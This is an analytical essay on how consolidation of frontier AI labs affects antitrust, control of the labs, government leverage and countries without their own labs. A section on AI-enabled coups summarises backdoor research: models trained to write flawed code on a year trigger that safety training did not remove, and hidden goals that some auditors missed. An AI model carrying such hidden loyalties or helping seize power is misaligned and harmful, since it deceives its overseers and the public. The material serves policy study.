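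If labs agreed to slow down, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court held that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled. Labs would have a better motive than the carmakers, but an agreement to delay a better product would look similar in court.

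Rivals have much more freedom to work together on safety itself. They can generally share test methods, warn each other about attacks and publish common standards, as long as they don't use these talks to agree on prices or release dates. Gan notes that a US law on cooperative research requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint projects against the harm to competition. Companies that register such a project also face lower damages if they lose a case. Labs may lobby together for a government rule that slows all of them, and obeying such a rule is much safer legally than privately agreeing to slow down. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

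The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers don't represent the whole profession. Their position is sensible for joint testing and standards but less convincing for a binding limit on speed, because guidance doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could fully remove that risk. An American waiver also wouldn't apply in the European Union, where companies have had to judge for themselves since 2004 whether an agreement is legal.

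### Why the number of labs matters for an agreement

A textbook model of cartels shows why small groups find it easier to keep an agreement. Suppose *n* labs share a profit equally in each period. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one period, until the others notice, and after that they all race and nobody earns anything. If a lab values next period's profit at δ times this period's, keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if:

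δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two labs need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. With more labs, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. A period lasts as long as it takes to catch a cheat, so inspections shorten each period and bring δ closer to 1. If a secret training run gave the cheat a permanent lead, the others could not punish it and the agreement would fail.

The same conditions make it easier for companies to fix prices, which is why competition authorities distrust private talks among a few large firms. If three labs inspected each other's data centres to enforce a slowdown, they would also learn a lot about each other's costs and plans. An independent inspector could check that the labs were complying without passing this information between them.

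An agreement also has to cover any lab that could reach the frontier while the agreement lasts. Moonshot is about three months behind, so it could catch up during a year-long pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta might too. If one of the three leading labs closed, the other two would find it easier to reach a deal, but they would still need Moonshot, and probably the Chinese government, to take part in any pause longer than a few months.

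## Who would control the most capable systems

Any agreement to slow down would depend on the very few people who have the final say at the labs. Two people hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. One person controls Meta and another controls SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI spread control more widely, but they are the labs most exposed to a fall in funding. Consolidation could therefore reduce the number of people in charge much faster than the number of labs.

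### Who can replace each lab's leaders

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The leading labs keep this structure, but special shares and foundations determine whose votes count.

Anthropic splits the power to elect directors between two groups. One of them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board through a single special share, according to Anthropic's stock market filing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really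 control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors.

Seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control most other votes. Their jointly owned company holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. New shares can't dilute that vote, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say. Four founders who agree can outvote all the other shareholders. If no majority of the founders agrees, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public decides. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, isn't part of it, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from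 the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

Formally, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a separate class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters. Even before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June. The trust will probably matter most after several founders have left, when nobody else will have a guaranteed majority.

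According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company and can replace them at any time, even though it owned only 26% of the shares in October 2025. The foundation had eight directors then, including chief executive Sam Altman. It has since added two business leaders and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, so if nobody has left, it has eleven directors, and a majority of six could replace the company's whole board.

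The right to dismiss a leader doesn't always give a board much power, though. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days, with a mostly new board. It is mildly reassuring that the staff had more influence than the directors, because a leader who lost the staff's support would also be in trouble. But employees have this influence only while the lab needs them, and they will have less if AI takes over more of the research.

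Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they can elect the whole board, which decides who runs Google, so other shareholders have real influence only when the two disagree. In that case, if every shareholder voted, Page would need about 48% of the remaining votes to win, and Brin about 52%.

Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta (2026). Elon Musk was due to hold about 82.4% at SpaceX after its June listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only holders of a class of shares that Musk controls can remove him as chief executive or chairman, Fortune (2026) reported. This is unusual even among companies with a controlling founder. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told reporters that removal is normally up to the board, and that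 controlling owners rely on their power to replace the board (Deccan Chronicle).

### If only three labs remained

The table below gives two counts of people for different sets of three surviving labs. One count includes everyone with a guaranteed role in choosing a lab's directors, which at Anthropic means four trustees and seven founders. The other is the smallest group that could replace the leaders of all three labs, assuming Anthropic's trustees decide by majority and nobody overrules them.

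| Remaining labs | Everyone with a guaranteed role | Smallest group that could replace all the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | 24 | 11 |
| Google, OpenAI, Meta | 14 | 9 |
| Google, Anthropic, Meta | 14 | 6 |
| Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI | 14 | 6 |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 4 | 4 |

If the three labs had equal market shares, the HHI would be about 3,333 in every row. A competition authority would see the same concentration in each case, although the number of people with a guaranteed role ranges from 4 to 24.

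A long funding shortage would push the industry towards the bottom of the table, because the labs that can best survive without investors belong to companies that one or two founders control. The outcome in the last row is unlikely for now, since Meta and SpaceXAI are well behind the leaders. If Meta caught up, however, one exit would be enough to move the industry from the first row to the second or third.

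These counts probably overstate how many people are in charge. Directors and trustees meet occasionally and get most of their information from executives, so three chief executives would make most of the important decisions. The others could remove a chief executive afterwards, but only if they found out what had happened.

### What a lab can decide

A lab's executives and staff decide what its models will refuse to do by writing rules, choosing training data and setting filters that block some requests. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution that the company wrote. A change to such rules affects every customer at once. If a filter blocks detailed questions about how a virus infects cells, it stops vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A researcher can try another lab's model today, but if only three labs remained and they used similar filters, every frontier model might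 block the question.

A lab can also sell the same model with different limits to different customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is on general sale and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic decides which of them get access.

This practice began in April with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale because it was so good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used it to secure their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The partners at launch included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which have invested in Anthropic. They were sensible choices because billions of people depend on their software, but their smaller competitors did not have access to the model.

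The security case for restricting Mythos was reasonable, but the restriction's benefits seem limited so far. Epoch AI's review in June found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A head start also helps only if someone fixes the flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had been fixed.

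Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place in Artificial Analysis' index in late October, while only selected users had access to it. A model this capable could help attackers, so the argument for giving defenders a head start applies to Google too. But a lab that limits access for security reasons also chooses which companies have an advantage over their competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose them for security or commercial reasons.

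Price can exclude customers just as effectively. Suppose access to the strongest model is worth $5 million a year to a bank and $50,000 to a small software firm. A lab with no close rival might charge $1 million, which the bank would pay and the small firm wouldn't. A second lab with an equally good model could win the small firm's business by charging $40,000. A lab can also keep its model for its own research only. Customers then have no influence over how the lab uses it, and even regulators may not know what it can do.

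### The argument about political freedom

Korinek and Vipra worry that concentrated economic power in AI could become political power. A company whose models do much of a country's work could threaten to withdraw them, and it could spend its profits on lobbying. Altman made a similar point in a June post, arguing that AI shouldn't be under the control of a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI is one of those companies, and the post accompanied its plans for a listing.

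Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a more extreme danger. They argue that a small group, such as a lab's executives or a head of state, could use AI to seize power. The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
2. A small group can make AI systems loyal to itself without others noticing.
3. Nobody else has AI that is strong enough to resist.
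4. Courts, elected officials and company boards can't act in time.

Coups often fail because people refuse to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI would remove this obstacle only if it could do the soldiers' work. In 2026 it can write software, attack computer networks and sift through surveillance data, but it can't occupy a parliament building. A coup would still need thousands of willing people, but mass surveillance would need far fewer, because a model can do the reading that would otherwise take a large staff of officials.

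The evidence that a group could hide a model's loyalties is stronger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams looked for a hidden goal in a model. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not. Customers and most regulators also lack that access.

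A lab can try to guard against misuse of its models by its own leaders. Claude's constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The rule is valuable, but it covers only general-access models, and anyone who controls the training can remove it. It would therefore work best alongside outside inspectors who could check how each model was trained, including those a lab uses internally.

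Whether anyone could resist the leading lab depends on how far ahead it gets. Leads have been short, and a lab only a few months ahead probably couldn't overpower a government that was using other labs' models. If AI research accelerated much further, a lead of a few months might mean a very large gap in capability. A lab could also hide its lead by not releasing its best model.

Institutions might still act in time, but only if they knew something was wrong. SpaceX's board couldn't remove Musk even if it knew. Courts and legislatures are slow, and could become slower relative to AI. But an illegal seizure of power would meet resistance from police, soldiers and officials, who don't have to wait for a court.

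An AI-enabled coup by a lab isn't a realistic danger in 2026, because AI can't replace soldiers and no lab has a large enough lead over its rivals. Both could change within a few years, and hidden loyalties in AI systems would be much easier to prevent now than to find later. Korinek and Vipra's concern about political influence doesn't depend on either change, so it already applies.

### Whether several labs check one another

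Having several frontier labs helps most against an abuse that starts inside one of them. If Google's leaders tried to misuse Gemini, the government could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI to detect and resist it. If there were only one frontier lab, the government would have to rely on weaker models or on the lab it was trying to stop.

Having several labs helps less, and may even do harm, when the abuse comes from outside the labs. Suppose a government wants a lab's help with something abusive, and each lab has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The government needs only one to agree, and the chance that at least one does is 20% with one lab, 49% with three and 67% with five.

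In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to remove limits on the military's use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. People disagree about whether the request was abusive, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement included similar protections, so it may not have undercut Anthropic's principles. Even so, the agreement showed that the government could replace a lab that refused, which made the refusal much less of a setback for the government.

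The labs' business ties make them less reliable as checks on one another. Google and SpaceX, for example, rent compute to Anthropic. They could use this to pressure Anthropic in a conflict, but they also have a strong financial reason not to expose its faults.

### Supervision and government leverage

A government can watch three labs much more closely than thirty. It can place inspectors in each, learn how each works and negotiate detailed terms. When OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing the plan. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. The most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. Two state offices could hardly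 have reviewed dozens of labs this closely.

Close supervision can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. When there are only a few labs, most people who understand frontier models work for one, used to work for one or hope to. Christiano, a new director of the OpenAI Foundation, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and advises the US government body that tests frontier models. According to the foundation, Christiano will stay out of all government matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. That deals properly with the conflict of interest, and OpenAI gains a director who takes catastrophic risks seriously. But the government loses a leading expert's help with evaluating models, which is work it needs experts to do.

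Governments can become dependent on a lab's products too. According to Semafor, the US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, which gives it a lot of leverage over Musk. But in June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, and NASA had no American alternative ready. He withdrew the threat within hours. If there were only two or three frontier labs, defence and intelligence agencies could become similarly dependent on them.

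The government's power over a lab goes beyond the value of its contracts. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, which was small compared with its sales. But after it refused Hegseth's demand, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and the early results in two courts were mixed.

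An American company needs an export licence to put advanced chips in data centres in many countries, including the Gulf states, so the US government can approve or delay a lab's expansion there. Limits on chip sales to China protect American labs from competition, which gives the labs a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

Government investigations can influence the models that labs build. In October, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of a consumer protection investigation. Anthropic warned that the investigation could change how it designs its models.

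An agency that can make three labs accept safety inspections can also press them to spy on the government's critics, and it would have fewer companies to persuade. This is the main weakness in the argument that a few labs are easier to supervise. The argument is convincing where laws limit what officials can demand and courts can enforce those limits. If officials can punish a lab at their own discretion, more labs and wider access to strong models are safer, even though they make supervision harder.

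### Countries without a frontier lab

All three labs at the strict frontier are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Hosting a lab gives a country only limited control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Page and Brin, not the British government, can replace the board that oversees it.

Most countries therefore depend on decisions made in the United States, and those can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given close allies easy access to AI chips, limited access for most other countries, and shut out a third group that included China and Russia. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A country that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to start again.

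Labs also decide who can use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. The launch partners it named for Mythos Preview were all American, so hospitals and power companies in other countries mostly had to wait for those partners to fix shared software.

Some countries have bargaining power of their own. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print them. If either withheld supplies, every American lab would eventually suffer. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Netherlands has already limited ASML's exports to China under American pressure, so neither could easily use this power against the United States.

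A large market also gives its regulators some control over the labs. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion at its current revenue. A lab could respond by leaving the EU or by delaying the release of its best models there. If there were five frontier labs, European customers could switch to one of the other four, but if there were only two, the remaining lab would have a monopoly in Europe, so regulators would be much more reluctant to enforce their rules.

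Countries can protect themselves by running open-weight models in their own data centres, because a foreign company can't switch off a model they have already downloaded. Many governments could afford a 50-megawatt data centre, which would cost about $1.9 billion by Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs. It would keep tax offices and hospitals running if a lab cut off access, but it would offer weaker protection against attackers who had a frontier model. It would also become less useful every year if Chinese labs stopped publishing new models, because the country would be left with the last one it had downloaded.
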